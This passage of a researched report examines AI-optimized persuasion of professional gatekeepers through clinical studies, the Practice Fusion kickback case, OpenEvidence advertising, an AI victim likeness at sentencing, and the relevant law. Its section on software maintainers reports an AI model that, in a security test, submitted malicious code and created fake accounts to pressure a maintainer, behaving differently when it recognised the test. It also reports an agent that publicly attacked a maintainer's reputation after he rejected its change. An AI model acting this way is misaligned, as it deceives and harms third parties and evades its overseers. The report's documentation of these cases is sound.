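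Making more arguments had a small and inconsistent effect. The four Qwen judges favored the advocate with more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the one with fewer. In the policy debates in the previous section, by contrast, the number of factual claims was closely correlated with how far members of the public changed their opinions.

Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges on the same arguments, so their results do not show that an AI judge is easier to sway than a human one. Better lawyers presumably help their clients before human judges too, and on hard questions a stronger argument may deserve to win. Earlier experiments suggested that practicing on an AI model would be a poor way to prepare for a human judge. The new danger is that if a judge is likely to consult a known chatbot, a wealthy litigant could generate hundreds of versions of a brief, test them on that chatbot, and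 submit the one that most often gets a favorable answer.

### Talking a medical AI out of the right answer

Medical questions with known answers can show whether persuasion improves or worsens an AI's decisions. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* used 308 multiple-choice questions similar to those in US medical licensing exams. After GPT-4o answered each question, a supposed clinician told it the answer was wrong and gave a different one, sometimes with a supporting explanation. This explanation was valid if GPT-4o had been wrong and fabricated if it had been right. The researchers had produced the fabrications beforehand by asking GPT-4o to justify each wrong option as if it were correct.

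| What the clinician offered besides a different answer | Right answers GPT-4o abandoned | Wrong answers GPT-4o corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Professional authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| A supporting view | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Both | 38.7% | 97.8% |

A plausible argument thus did far more damage than a title. But valid views persuaded GPT-4o three times as often as fabricated ones, and a model that rejected every argument would also have rejected the useful corrections.

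Whether this openness helps depends on how often the AI is right when it and the clinician disagree. If the AI is initially right in a share *r* of disagreements and the clinician always gives a supporting view, the AI is right in 0.688*r* + 0.935(1 − *r*) of them after discussion. This is an improvement only if *r* is below 0.75. For example, discussion would raise the AI's accuracy in these disagreements from 60% to about 79%, but lower it from 90% to about 71%. These figures assume that mistaken clinicians give views as persuasive as the fabricated ones, and many probably do not.

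A sponsor could exploit this weakness without access to the doctor's account. A representative could give her a persuasive but misleading argument, which she might paste into an assistant to check. If the assistant accepts it, she has what looks like independent confirmation. The experiment did not test this situation, and real clinical questions rarely come with five fixed options.

The results for fabricated views cover only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers tested newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-plus, on other kinds of pressure, and the newer models were not consistently harder to sway. When three physicians unanimously disagreed without offering a reason or an alternative, GPT-4o abandoned 9.7% of its right answers, Qwen3.7-plus 28.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 39.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a physician's answer in 16.6% of disagreements when the prompt said that the physician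 had been right in all nine previous cases, compared with 4.1% when it had no information about past cases.

The effect of the three physicians almost disappeared when the prompt included a sentence stating that the current clinical guideline supported the model's original answer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 then abandoned none of their right answers, and Qwen3.7-plus abandoned 0.4%. None of the models checked whether such a guideline existed. The claim always supported the right answer in this experiment, so it is unknown whether an invented guideline would protect a wrong answer equally well.

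## Cases of software and AI influencing professional decisions

An opioid maker paid to put its message in doctors' software years before anyone tested drug ads on chatbots. The software came from Practice Fusion, whose electronic health records let doctors look up a patient's history, write notes and send prescriptions. Practice Fusion admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from the opioid maker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The January 2020 announcement did not name the opioid maker, but Purdue Pharma, whose sales visits Staiger and colleagues studied, pleaded guilty later that year to conspiring to pay Practice Fusion.

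### Practice Fusion's pain alert

Health-record software often alerts doctors when a patient's record meets certain conditions, such as an overdue vaccination. Practice Fusion, a maker of such software, asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion promised its client a good return because doctors would prescribe more opioids.

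The alert went live in July 2016. Bloomberg News reported in 2020 that the alert asked about the patient's pain level and then offered a menu of treatments that included an opioid prescription. Also in 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued guidelines warning of addiction and overdose. Prosecutors alleged that the alert was inconsistent with those guidelines, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020).

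The alert appeared while the doctor was treating the patient, in a program that doctors relied on for unbiased medical information. A doctor who hears a sales representative's pitch may have forgotten it by the time a suitable patient arrives.

Prosecutors stated in the criminal charging document that the alert fired more than 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019, and that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. This comparison does not show how much the alert changed prescribing, because an alert about pain appears mostly to doctors whose patients are in pain, and those doctors would prescribe more opioids anyway.

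The alert could have been profitable even if it almost never changed what a doctor prescribed. Each time it appeared, it cost the sponsor less than half a cent. If an extra prescription and its refills were worth $300, the value that Montoya and colleagues used for a different drug, about 3,300 extra prescriptions would have covered the cost, or one for every 70,000 times the alert appeared. At that rate, almost every doctor could have truthfully reported that the alert had never changed her decisions.

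Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of $25.4 million, the forfeiture of nearly $1 million, and about $118.6 million in civil settlements with the federal government and states. Prosecutors charged the company with two felonies under the federal law against health care kickbacks, but agreed to postpone the prosecution if it met certain conditions. It had to publish documents about its conduct and let an independent organization review any future sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The Justice Department described this as the first criminal case against a health-record vendor. The law firm Crowell & Moring saw the case as a warning to drug makers and doctors as well as software vendors.

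The civil settlements also covered 13 other sponsored alerts and false claims about the software's features, so their size does not measure the harm from the pain alert. The government alleged that Practice Fusion let drug companies choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the conditions that triggered it and, in some cases, write its text. Practice Fusion did not admit these civil allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice said that the alerts "did not always reflect accepted medical standards", so some may have. A sponsored reminder about a useful but neglected treatment could help patients, although the sponsor would have little reason to mention a cheaper alternative.

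The pain alert apparently followed fixed rules, and nothing in the public account suggests that it used AI, so it was not AI-optimized persuasion. But the case shows that a sponsor was willing to pay for influence inside a clinical tool and that a vendor was willing to sell it. A newer system could learn which doctors act on alerts and which wording works best on each doctor.

### Advertising on OpenEvidence

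OpenEvidence, a free assistant that answers doctors' clinical questions, also gives drug companies a way to reach doctors as they make decisions. About 65% of US doctors reportedly used it in April 2026. OpenEvidence (2026) announced in July that physicians in a study by Stanford and Harvard researchers had chosen it over all other AI chatbots combined. This popularity makes access to the platform more valuable to advertisers, but it isn't evidence that the answers are right.

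Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of OpenEvidence, told MedCity News (2026) that the company shows doctors an ad during the few seconds its software needs to find evidence and write an answer, then removes the ad once the answer is ready. The ads can match a doctor's specialty and interests. eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* describes them as short videos from drug and device companies that appear based on what doctors are searching for.

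Advertisers pay a great deal to reach this audience. The investment research firm Sacra, in *OpenEvidence at $50M/year growing 30% MoM*, put the price of a thousand ad views at $70 to $150 or more, compared with $5 to $15 for an average ad on Facebook or Instagram. It estimated that OpenEvidence's annualized revenue rose from $7.9 million in December 2024 to $50 million in June 2025. Later reporting by The Information, cited in EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians’ medical search*, put advertising revenue at about $150 million a year.

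These figures are hard to reconcile. OpenEvidence supported 18 million consultations in December 2025, according to eWeek. At that rate, $150 million a year is about 69 cents per consultation, while Sacra's prices work out to 7 to 15 cents per ad view. Doctors may see several ads during a consultation, prices may have risen, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

Nadler says the ad and the answer "are always separate". If so, the ads should not sway its answers the way drug ads swayed the models in the tests Shryock reported. No public evidence suggests that advertisers have shaped its answers.

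But keeping an ad separate from the answer does not stop it from influencing the doctor. Suppose she asks which blood thinner suits an older patient with weak kidneys, and the answer lists three acceptable drugs. If she has just watched a video about one of them, she may choose that one, even though the answer was neutral. Companies presumably buy the ads because they expect this kind of effect. An ad that disappears before the answer arrives is less distracting, but the doctor can't look back at it to check its claims against the evidence.

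Sponsors may also influence the answers through the research the platform draws on. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* lists the New England Journal of Medicine, the JAMA Network and the Cochrane reviews among its content partners. These are respected sources, but medical journals also publish trials that drug companies design and pay for. James Phimister, an adviser to OpenEvidence's chief executive, gave a keynote at the 2026 meeting of the International Society for Medical Publication Professionals about how information reaches doctors at the point of care. The society's members include people who plan and write up drug companies' research. They have a legitimate interest in AI systems reporting their trials correctly, but they also have a commercial interest in how often those trials appear in the answers.

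Criticism of OpenEvidence has focused on conflicts of interest, such as the company's ties to the largest study of its use. A lawsuit between OpenEvidence and its rival Doximity, a physician network that also depends on advertising, might have revealed more of OpenEvidence's practices, but the two companies settled in October 2026. The dispute involved claims of corporate espionage and harassment (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

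The case for advertising is that it makes OpenEvidence free, so a clinic with little money can use it on the same terms as a rich hospital. Nadler says a doctor would need nine hours a day to read only the new evidence in the ten leading journals and the latest changes to her specialty's guidelines. He is arguing for his own company's product, but doctors do miss useful findings, as the studies of Seroquel and Crestor suggested.

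No published study appears to have measured whether the ads change prescribing. At 69 cents per consultation and $300 per extra prescription, the ads would break even if only about one consultation in 430 led to an extra prescription. If doctors would otherwise prescribe the drug in 20% of relevant consultations, a standard calculation suggests that a randomized test would need about 470,000 consultations with the ad and as many without it to detect an effect of that size.

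OpenEvidence could run a test of that size, which few outside researchers could do. It would have enough data in about five months even if only 1% of its consultations concerned the right type of drug. It would also need to link the consultations to prescriptions. The prescriber-level data that drug companies already buy could help by allowing a comparison between doctors randomly assigned to see the ad and those who were not.

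OpenEvidence is moving into the kind of software that carried Practice Fusion's alert. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported on December 4, 2026, that the company was offering hospitals free use across their whole systems, connected to their electronic health records. The connection could make answers more useful because the assistant might take account of a patient's other drugs and test results without the doctor typing them in. If the hospital version carries ads, the same information could make them much better targeted. Hospitals can set conditions before accepting the tool, unlike individual doctors who download a free app.

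### An AI likeness of a victim addresses an Arizona judge

In court, the person trying to influence the decision may be a grieving relative. On May 1, 2025, Judge Todd Lang sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas in Phoenix for killing Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, in a 2021 road rage incident. A jury had convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that nearly 50 people submitted written statements on Pelkey's behalf and ten spoke. His sister, Stacey Wales, spoke last and played an almost four-minute video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court.

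Wales wrote the words herself. Her husband and his business partner, who had made similar videos of dead company founders for corporate clients, used AI tools to animate a photo of Pelkey and reproduce his voice. The likeness first said that AI had created it, then told Horcasitas that the two men could probably have been friends in another life and that it believed in forgiveness. Wales said she deliberately left out a request for a particular sentence because she did not know what her brother would have wanted.

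"Our goal was to make the judge cry," she said, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar* (2025). Lang told the family, "I loved that AI, and thank you for that." He called the forgiveness genuine and said he felt like calling the victim Christopher, although he always used last names in court. He also noted that the family had demanded the maximum sentence, but that he had not heard Christopher ask for it.

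Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter. Prosecutors had asked for nine years, according to PetaPixel, or nine and a half, according to Court TV. Many reports called the sentence the maximum, but Martinson gives the range for manslaughter in Arizona as seven to 21 years. The accounts probably differ because a judge needs a formal finding of aggravating circumstances to go above ten and a half years, and the prosecution had not proposed any.

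Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, argued that the video must have lengthened the sentence. Lang had found three reasons for leniency and could not lawfully find any for severity, yet he gave a longer sentence than prosecutors requested. But prosecutors also wanted Horcasitas to serve a separate term of more than two years for endangerment afterward, for a total of more than 11 years. Lang let the two terms run concurrently, so the total was shorter than prosecutors sought, which is some evidence against Lamm's claim.

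Lamm had not objected when Wales played the video, and Arizona does not require victims to show their statements to the defense beforehand. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the victims argued on appeal that the video clearly credited Wales and was no different from other videos at sentencing hearings. The appeal took 17 months. The Arizona Court of Appeals docket for *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) had 92 entries by early July.

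On September 30, 2026, the appeals court upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) summarizes the court's reasoning. The court accepted the real footage of Pelkey but found the artificial part unreliable because it presented his sister's ideas as his own words. Telling the judge that AI had made the video did not fix this problem. The court could not determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but found that Lang had relied on it and that this made the hearing fundamentally unfair.

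The appeals judges compared the video with photographs from an earlier murder case, which showed a police officer's children at his grave. A court had found that those photographs almost crossed the line into prejudice. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, Gault (2026) quotes the new ruling: "The AI video crossed that line." One reason was that the photographs, unlike the video, had recorded a real event.

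Lang will decide the new sentence if the ruling stands. Wales plans to return and read the same words aloud. This would be close to an experiment on the video's effect, with the same judge and script but no AI likeness. However, Lang knows what he decided last time and why the appeals court objected, so he might shorten the sentence in response to the ruling or repeat it to be consistent.

It is also unclear whether the video moved Lang toward a lighter or a harsher sentence. Its message of forgiveness may have encouraged leniency, but the video may also have made Pelkey seem more real and his death a greater loss. Wales told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. Lang had also heard from many other people who loved Pelkey, and nobody can know what he would have decided without the video.

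People chose the message and the moment, and AI supplied only the face and voice, so this was not AI-optimized persuasion. Wales also had no commercial interest in the result. But the case illustrates a danger for judges, because Lang knew the likeness was artificial and still described the forgiveness as genuine. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, told Martinson that a likeness asking for a harsh sentence might lead a judge to impose one.

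Appellate review worked here partly because Lang described his reaction on the record. In Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment, by contrast, the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant characteristics that seemed to have influenced them. If Lang had imposed the same sentence without commenting on the video, Horcasitas's appeal would have been much weaker.

### Why no purchasing case has surfaced

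There appears to be no publicly documented case of a supplier using AI to win over a purchasing official. Suppliers very likely use language models to help write bids, as many offices now do for other documents. This would count as AI-optimized persuasion if the model chose the arguments most likely to appeal to a particular buyer. But a losing bidder or an auditor sees only the finished bid, which looks much the same whether a person or a model chose its arguments.

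The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nothing is happening. Outsiders learned the details of Practice Fusion's arrangement because federal investigators obtained them, and the settlement came more than three years after the pain alert launched. A similar arrangement that began in 2025 might not become public until 2029.

The Practice Fusion case included one deception aimed at an official check on software, though it didn't involve AI. Doctors could receive federal incentive payments for using certified health-record software. The government alleged that Practice Fusion falsely told the certifying body that its software could export patients' records in a required format. The company switched the export feature off after obtaining the certificate. The certifier was a gatekeeper for public money, and a false statement about a product was apparently enough to mislead it. AI could help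 a supplier make such statements more convincing, or help an official check them by testing the product.

### Pressure on people who maintain software

The clearest cases of an AI acting on its own against a gatekeeper come from open-source software. Anyone can propose changes to the code, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which to accept. If a maintainer accepts harmful code, the damage falls on third parties, the people and companies that use the software.

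In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was examining the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, said that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

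No sponsor wanted this result, but the method would be useful to one. A maintainer who hears from several apparently independent users may conclude that a change is important. A company using people to create this impression would have to recruit them and trust them to keep quiet, whereas an AI agent can write under several names at almost no extra cost.

When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often called such an attack harmful when asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing the test. The original test gave the model internet access with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. It therefore shows that a model can attempt this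 kind of pressure, but not how often one would in ordinary use.

An earlier real-world dispute began in February 2026, when an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python programming library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project required a human to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice against AI. It had looked through his contributions to the project and used them to portray him as a hypocrite.

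Shambaugh publicly described the episode as an attempt to get code accepted by attacking a gatekeeper's reputation. The agent later posted an apology, and the project did not accept the change. The proposed code was meant to make the library slightly faster, so the agent may have been right about the technical question. But its post attacking Shambaugh gave him no new reason to accept the code, and instead made refusing it more harmful to him personally.

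The agent's operator was anonymous, and it is hard to establish how much of the attack was the operator's idea. The attempt failed against a maintainer who was willing to answer in public. A less confident volunteer might have given in or stopped reviewing contributions, and either outcome might have left no record traceable to the agent.

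## What anti-inducement law covers and what it leaves out

Prosecutors could charge Practice Fusion over its pain alert because an opioid maker had paid for it. If the opioid maker had instead used an AI system to persuade doctors one at a time, the same statute would probably not have applied. Most laws against improper influence on professionals restrict payments and gifts, not arguments. Other rules cover misleading messages, private contact with judges and the use of personal data, but they leave sponsors a lot of room to have an AI present true facts selectively.

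### The Anti-Kickback Statute

The Anti-Kickback Statute is the main US criminal law against buying medical decisions. Under the U.S. Code's *Criminal penalties for acts involving Federal health care programs* (2018), anyone who offers, pays, requests or takes a kickback faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Prosecutors have to prove that the deal involved something of value, that it concerned business a federal health program pays for, and that the accused had the required intent.

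The statute's term for a thing of value is "remuneration", which includes cash and benefits in kind. There is no minimum amount, as McBride, Llanes and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Health Care Anti-Kickback Law at the State Level*, so even a sandwich can count.

Information can also count as an inducement. McGuireWoods' *OIG Clears Pathway for Free Supplemental Cancer Screening Report* (2026) describes a company that wanted to give patients who took its colorectal cancer test a free report on signs of other cancers. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) found that the free report would implicate the statute. It still decided not to penalize the company, partly because the educational materials were neutral and no doctor would be paid, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. But a laboratory result, unlike an ordinary sales argument,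 is a service with its own value.

To violate the federal Anti-Kickback Statute, a person must act "knowingly and willfully". Defendants need not have known about the statute, but courts generally require proof that they knew their conduct was unlawful. A payment can violate the statute if one of its purposes was to win business, even if it also covered real work. A federal appeals court established this "one purpose" test in *United States v. Greber* (1985), after a heart-monitoring company paid fees to the doctors who sent it patients. HHS OIG (1997) applied the same test to free services for nursing homes. Paying a fair market price is not a complete defense, according to an answer added in April 2026 to HHS OIG's *General Questions Regarding Certain Fraud and Abuse Authorities*.

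That requirement could be hard to meet if an AI agent came up with an inducement by itself. Suppose a company tells an agent to increase prescriptions, and the agent starts offering doctors free help with their billing. Prosecutors would have to show that a person at the company knew about the offers. No court appears to have decided such a case.

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute covers business paid for by programs such as Medicare, Medicaid and military health insurance. It does not cover prescriptions paid for by private insurers, although some states have their own kickback laws. It applies to payments for recommending a drug as well as for ordering one, so the recipient of an illegal payment does not have to be a doctor.

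### How a kickback becomes a false claim

A Medicare claim that results from a kickback also counts as false under the False Claims Act, which creates most of the financial risk. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each claim. If a kickback led to 1,000 prescriptions that cost Medicare $100 each, triple the loss is only $300,000, but the penalties add at least $14 million. Whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep a share of the money. Horty Springer (2025) describes a $487 million judgment against Precision Lens and its owner after the company gave lavish gifts to doctors who ordered its products. The judgment was later cut to $216.7 million.

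Appeals courts disagree about what "resulting from" a kickback means. Suppose gifts raise the number of a doctor's Medicare patients who receive a drug from 20 to 22. One appeals court requires only a link between the kickback and the claim, so all 22 claims could be false. At least three others require proof that the doctor would not have prescribed the drug without the kickback. Only two of the prescriptions meet that test, and nobody can tell which two. The stricter reading makes it hard to recover money when influence changes a few decisions among many, as AI-optimized persuasion probably would. The government can sometimes avoid the problem by showing that someone falsely certified compliance with the anti-kickback statute, and a criminal case doesn't require proof that the kickback changed a prescription.

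### Disclosure and gift limits in the US, EU and UK

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give to doctors, certain other prescribers and teaching hospitals, but it does not ban payments. The government publishes the reports in the register that Perlis and Perlis and many later researchers used. Companies could originally leave out items worth less than $10 unless a doctor's total for the year exceeded $100, and both limits rise with inflation.

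In the EU, Directive 2001/83/EC allows a company promoting a medicine to give prescribers only things that are "inexpensive and relevant to the practice of medicine or pharmacy". Hospitality at promotional events must be strictly limited to the event's main purpose, and doctors may not ask for or accept anything the rules forbid. Unlike the Anti-Kickback Statute, these limits apply whoever pays for the medicine.

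The UK's Bribery Act 2010 applies to all three professions. Under the Act, it is a crime to offer someone a "financial or other advantage" to get them to perform their work improperly, or to reward them for doing so. Work is improper if it falls short of the good faith, impartiality or trustworthiness that a reasonable person in the UK would expect. A supplier who gives a council officer a holiday in return for a contract clearly breaks this law, but one who convinces the officer with a good argument does not, because the officer has received no advantage and done nothing improper.

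### Private contact with judges and purchasing officials

Judges have stronger protection because the rules cover arguments as well as gifts. The Code of Conduct for United States Judges, which applies to federal judges below the Supreme Court, bars them from considering ex parte communications, which are communications about a pending or impending case that reach the judge without the other side present. A judge who receives one should promptly tell the parties what it was about and let them respond if they ask to. Professional rules also forbid lawyers from making such contact.

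The ban applies only when there is a case, so it would not have stopped companies from paying for the Manne economics course. It is also unclear how the ban applies to a judge who consults a chatbot, because a chatbot resembles both a legal expert and a legal database. The code lets a judge get written advice from a disinterested legal expert only if she tells the parties beforehand and lets them respond, but she can search a legal database without telling anyone. If judges treat a chatbot as a database, a sponsor that managed to bias its answers would gain much of the benefit of a private conversation with the judge.

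The Procurement Integrity Act bars officials from disclosing a competitor's bid or the government's confidential plans for evaluating bids before a federal contract is awarded, and it bars suppliers from knowingly obtaining them. On larger contracts, an official who discusses working for a bidder must report the discussion and either reject the job or step aside from the purchase. The Act doesn't stop a supplier from using AI to study past awards and predict which arguments an official will like, as long as nobody gives the AI a rival's confidential prices.

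Separate ethics rules let most federal employees accept gifts worth up to $20 per occasion and $50 a year from a company that wants their agency's business. A free subscription to an AI tool that normally costs $20 a month would exceed the yearly limit in its third month. A chatbot that anyone can use for free would generally not count as a gift. An official who buys software for a school district follows state or local rules instead, which vary.

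### An AI agent that only argues

Suppose a drug company's AI agent emails a doctor every week. It answers her questions and cites real trials that favor the company's drug, but it offers no meal, payment or free service. The Anti-Kickback Statute usually would not apply, because the doctor gets nothing of value in return for prescribing. Ordinary sales visits to doctors with Medicare patients are legal, but every one could be a crime if product information alone counted as remuneration. The Sunshine Act, the EU's gift limits and the Bribery Act do not cover the agent either, for much the same reason.

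How persuasive the agent is makes no difference under these laws. An email does not count as a payment just because the doctor was chosen for her predicted responsiveness or a thousand versions of the message were tested.

The agent's legal position could change during a single conversation. If it writes a letter to an insurer at the doctor's request, it does work that she or her staff would otherwise have to do. In a 1997 letter on nursing homes, HHS OIG treated free services of this kind as a benefit to the recipient. A company that wanted to avoid risk under the statute would therefore have to stop its agent from helping with tasks unrelated to the drug.

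HHS OIG does not appear to have published guidance on AI agents that promote drugs to doctors. Its January 2026 bulletin on drug companies' direct sales to patients gives no guidance on companies' arrangements with doctors, according to Mondaq's *OIG Issues New Guidance on DTC Drug Sales and AKS Risk*.

The same agent would break the rules if it wrote privately to a judge about its owner's lawsuit. It could usually write to a purchasing official before bidding opened, but most agencies control contact with bidders much more tightly after that.

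### A free AI tool for doctors

The company might give the doctor a free AI assistant. HHS OIG's test for this kind of gift dates from 1991, when companies were giving doctors free computers. HHS OIG's *Free Computers, Facsimile Machines and Other Goods* (1997) explains that a computer that can only print the company's laboratory test results has no independent value to the doctor, while an ordinary personal computer does and may well be an illegal inducement. HHS OIG's *Provision of Free Goods and Services* (1997) found no reason to treat free consulting differently.

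By that test, a chatbot that answers questions only about the company's own drug is probably safe. An assistant that also writes patient notes and handles billing is much riskier. If a similar product costs $100 a month, the company is giving each doctor a benefit worth $1,200 a year.

Among other factors, HHS OIG examines how the company decides who gets the equipment. A company that offered the tool to every doctor could say that it wanted to improve care. If a company instead used AI to rank doctors by how many extra prescriptions each free subscription would produce, the ranking would be strong evidence of an illegal purpose.

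Proving intent is still difficult. McKesson, a drug distributor, gave cancer clinics free software that helped them compare the profit from interchangeable drugs. A former employee sued, claiming the software was a kickback for buying drugs from McKesson. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his federal claim because he had not adequately alleged that the company knew its conduct was unlawful. A company with clearer warnings from its lawyers might lose, so the ruling does not establish that giving away such software is legally safe.

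HHS OIG has created "safe harbors", which protect certain arrangements if they meet every condition. One covers donated health-record software, but a drug company would have difficulty using it. *HHS Issues Final Anti-Kickback Safe Harbors and Stark Exceptions for Donations* (Butler, 2006) lists the permitted donors as health plans and providers of services that federal programs cover. Recipients generally have to pay 15% of the cost, and regulators only partly relaxed that requirement in 2020 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2020).

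OpenEvidence is a harder case because the company gives doctors the tool but sells advertisements, not drugs. The statute covers indirect remuneration, so a prosecutor could argue that advertisers are paying for a gift to doctors. The advertisers could reply that they are buying advertising space, as they have long done in medical journals that doctors receive free. No court appears to have ruled on this for an AI assistant.

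### A paid alert in clinical software

The law is clearest when a sponsor pays a software company to recommend the sponsor's product, as in the Practice Fusion case. HHS OIG's April 2026 guidance gives a similar example, in which a health care provider or supplier pays a health-record vendor to recommend it through the vendor's software. The doctor doesn't have to receive anything for the law to apply, because the vendor is paid for the recommendation.

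HHS OIG also addressed paid placement in a 2026 opinion on a digital platform that hospitals use to arrange care for patients who are about to leave. It concluded that companies could violate the statute by paying for an advantage in getting these patients (Clark Hill, *OIG Warns That Paying for Preferential Access to Referral Opportunities May Violate*, 2026). The same reasoning would probably apply if a drug company paid an AI assistant's owner to list its drug first.

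A clearly labeled advertisement beside an unchanged answer is less likely to count as the vendor's own recommendation. An advertisement whose text also enters the model's prompt is an intermediate case. The vendor might not have promised a recommendation, but tests by Omar and colleagues showed that some models would make one anyway. A vendor that knew about those results and kept selling the placement would have difficulty claiming the effect was accidental.

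The Sunshine Act does not fill this gap, because it does not require companies to report payments to software vendors. A patient could find no payments to her doctor in the register and still have received a drug because of an alert that a company paid for.

Prompts in clinical software can be a concern even when no outside sponsor pays for them. Libman Education reports that HHS OIG's guidance for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans within Medicare, mentions AI prompts in medical records that encourage unsupported diagnoses. Such diagnoses can increase what Medicare pays a plan, so the plan itself could profit from a biased prompt.

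### An AI-written brief filed in court

US law generally allows a company to openly file a brief that it has tuned with AI to persuade the chatbot its judge is known to use. The judge receives nothing of value, and the other side gets a copy and can reply.

The lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents. She may not cite invented rulings, and she must disclose a binding precedent that goes against her client if her opponent has missed it. This duty limits selective argument more than any rule on drug representatives does, but it covers only binding legal authority. She can still leave out unhelpful rulings from other courts and present the facts in whatever order the chatbot rated most persuasive. Some judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, but that disclosure would not reveal that the brief had been optimized for the judge's assistant.

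A lawyer who hid an instruction in the case file for the judge's chatbot to find would very likely violate the ban on ex parte contact and the duty of honesty to the court. The opposing lawyer would not see the instruction and could not answer it, so it would work like a secret message to the judge.

### Rules on the message itself

When a drug company offers no inducement, the main restrictions are on what it says. US law requires drug promotion to be truthful, not misleading and balanced in its account of risks and benefits. A message can be misleading because it leaves out an important fact, so these rules would prohibit an AI agent from hiding a serious side effect. They are less useful against an agent that mentions every major risk but tailors its choice of favorable findings to each doctor.

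Companies must also send promotional material to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they first use it. That works well for a brochure, but a chatbot might write a different reply to each of 10,000 doctors, and it is unclear how the agency could review them all.

Doctors may prescribe a drug for a use the FDA has not approved (an off-label use), but companies generally may not promote it for that use. Up to a fifth of prescriptions are off-label, according to *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024). Lopez-Martinez asked the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet 14,300 computer-generated questions about 35 drugs with known off-label uses. An automatic detector found off-label uses in 15.4% of the answers. Adjusting for the detector's error rates in a sample checked by people gives an estimate of about 16%.

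Lopez-Martinez calls these answers off-label promotion, but the US restrictions apply mainly to a drug's maker and those acting for it, so an independent assistant may be able to suggest a use that the maker's own chatbot could not. This can help patients when the evidence for an unapproved use is good. It also gives a company a reason to place favorable material about such uses in the sources that assistants draw on.

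FDA guidance from January 2025 allows companies to send doctors scientific information about off-label uses under certain conditions. The guidance, which is not binding, advises against using persuasive marketing techniques, such as celebrity endorsements, in these messages. It is unclear whether choosing studies by their predicted effect on a particular doctor would count as such a technique.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

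The EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if all of these conditions are met:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques aim to distort someone's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
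3. The person makes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "someone else" matter for gatekeepers, because harm to a patient counts even if the doctor suffers none.

The other conditions are hard to meet. The ban could well apply if an AI agent secretly exploited a doctor's fear of lawsuits to make her prescribe an opioid that injured a patient. But if the agent showed her true but one-sided evidence, and she switched 60 patients to an equally effective but more expensive drug, a regulator would have to prove that the evidence was manipulative and that it appreciably impaired her judgment. The harm can be financial, but each insured patient may lose very little, and it is uncertain whether the insurer's total loss would be enough. The Act's preamble also says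 that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The AI Act separately classifies systems intended to help judges research or apply the law as high-risk and requires, among other things, documentation and human oversight. These requirements cover the AI tools that assist judges, so they would not restrict a litigant's AI that writes briefs.

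### Profiling judges in France and doctors in Vermont

Another way to limit AI-optimized persuasion is to restrict the data it needs. In March 2019, France banned the reuse of judges' and court clerks' names to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants choosing their court strategically.

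A French company can still analyze rulings by court or type of case, as long as it doesn't profile individual judges. But the ban makes no exception for research in the public interest, so a study of French judges like Ash and colleagues' study of the Manne course could be a crime.

Vermont tried a narrower restriction for doctors. A 2007 law barred pharmacies from selling prescriber-level data for marketing, and drug companies from using it in marketing, unless the doctor consented. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), Vermont's legislature had found that the data helped sales representatives choose which doctors to visit and tailor presentations to each doctor's style and attitudes. The law allowed other uses, such as health research and enforcing insurers' lists of preferred drugs.

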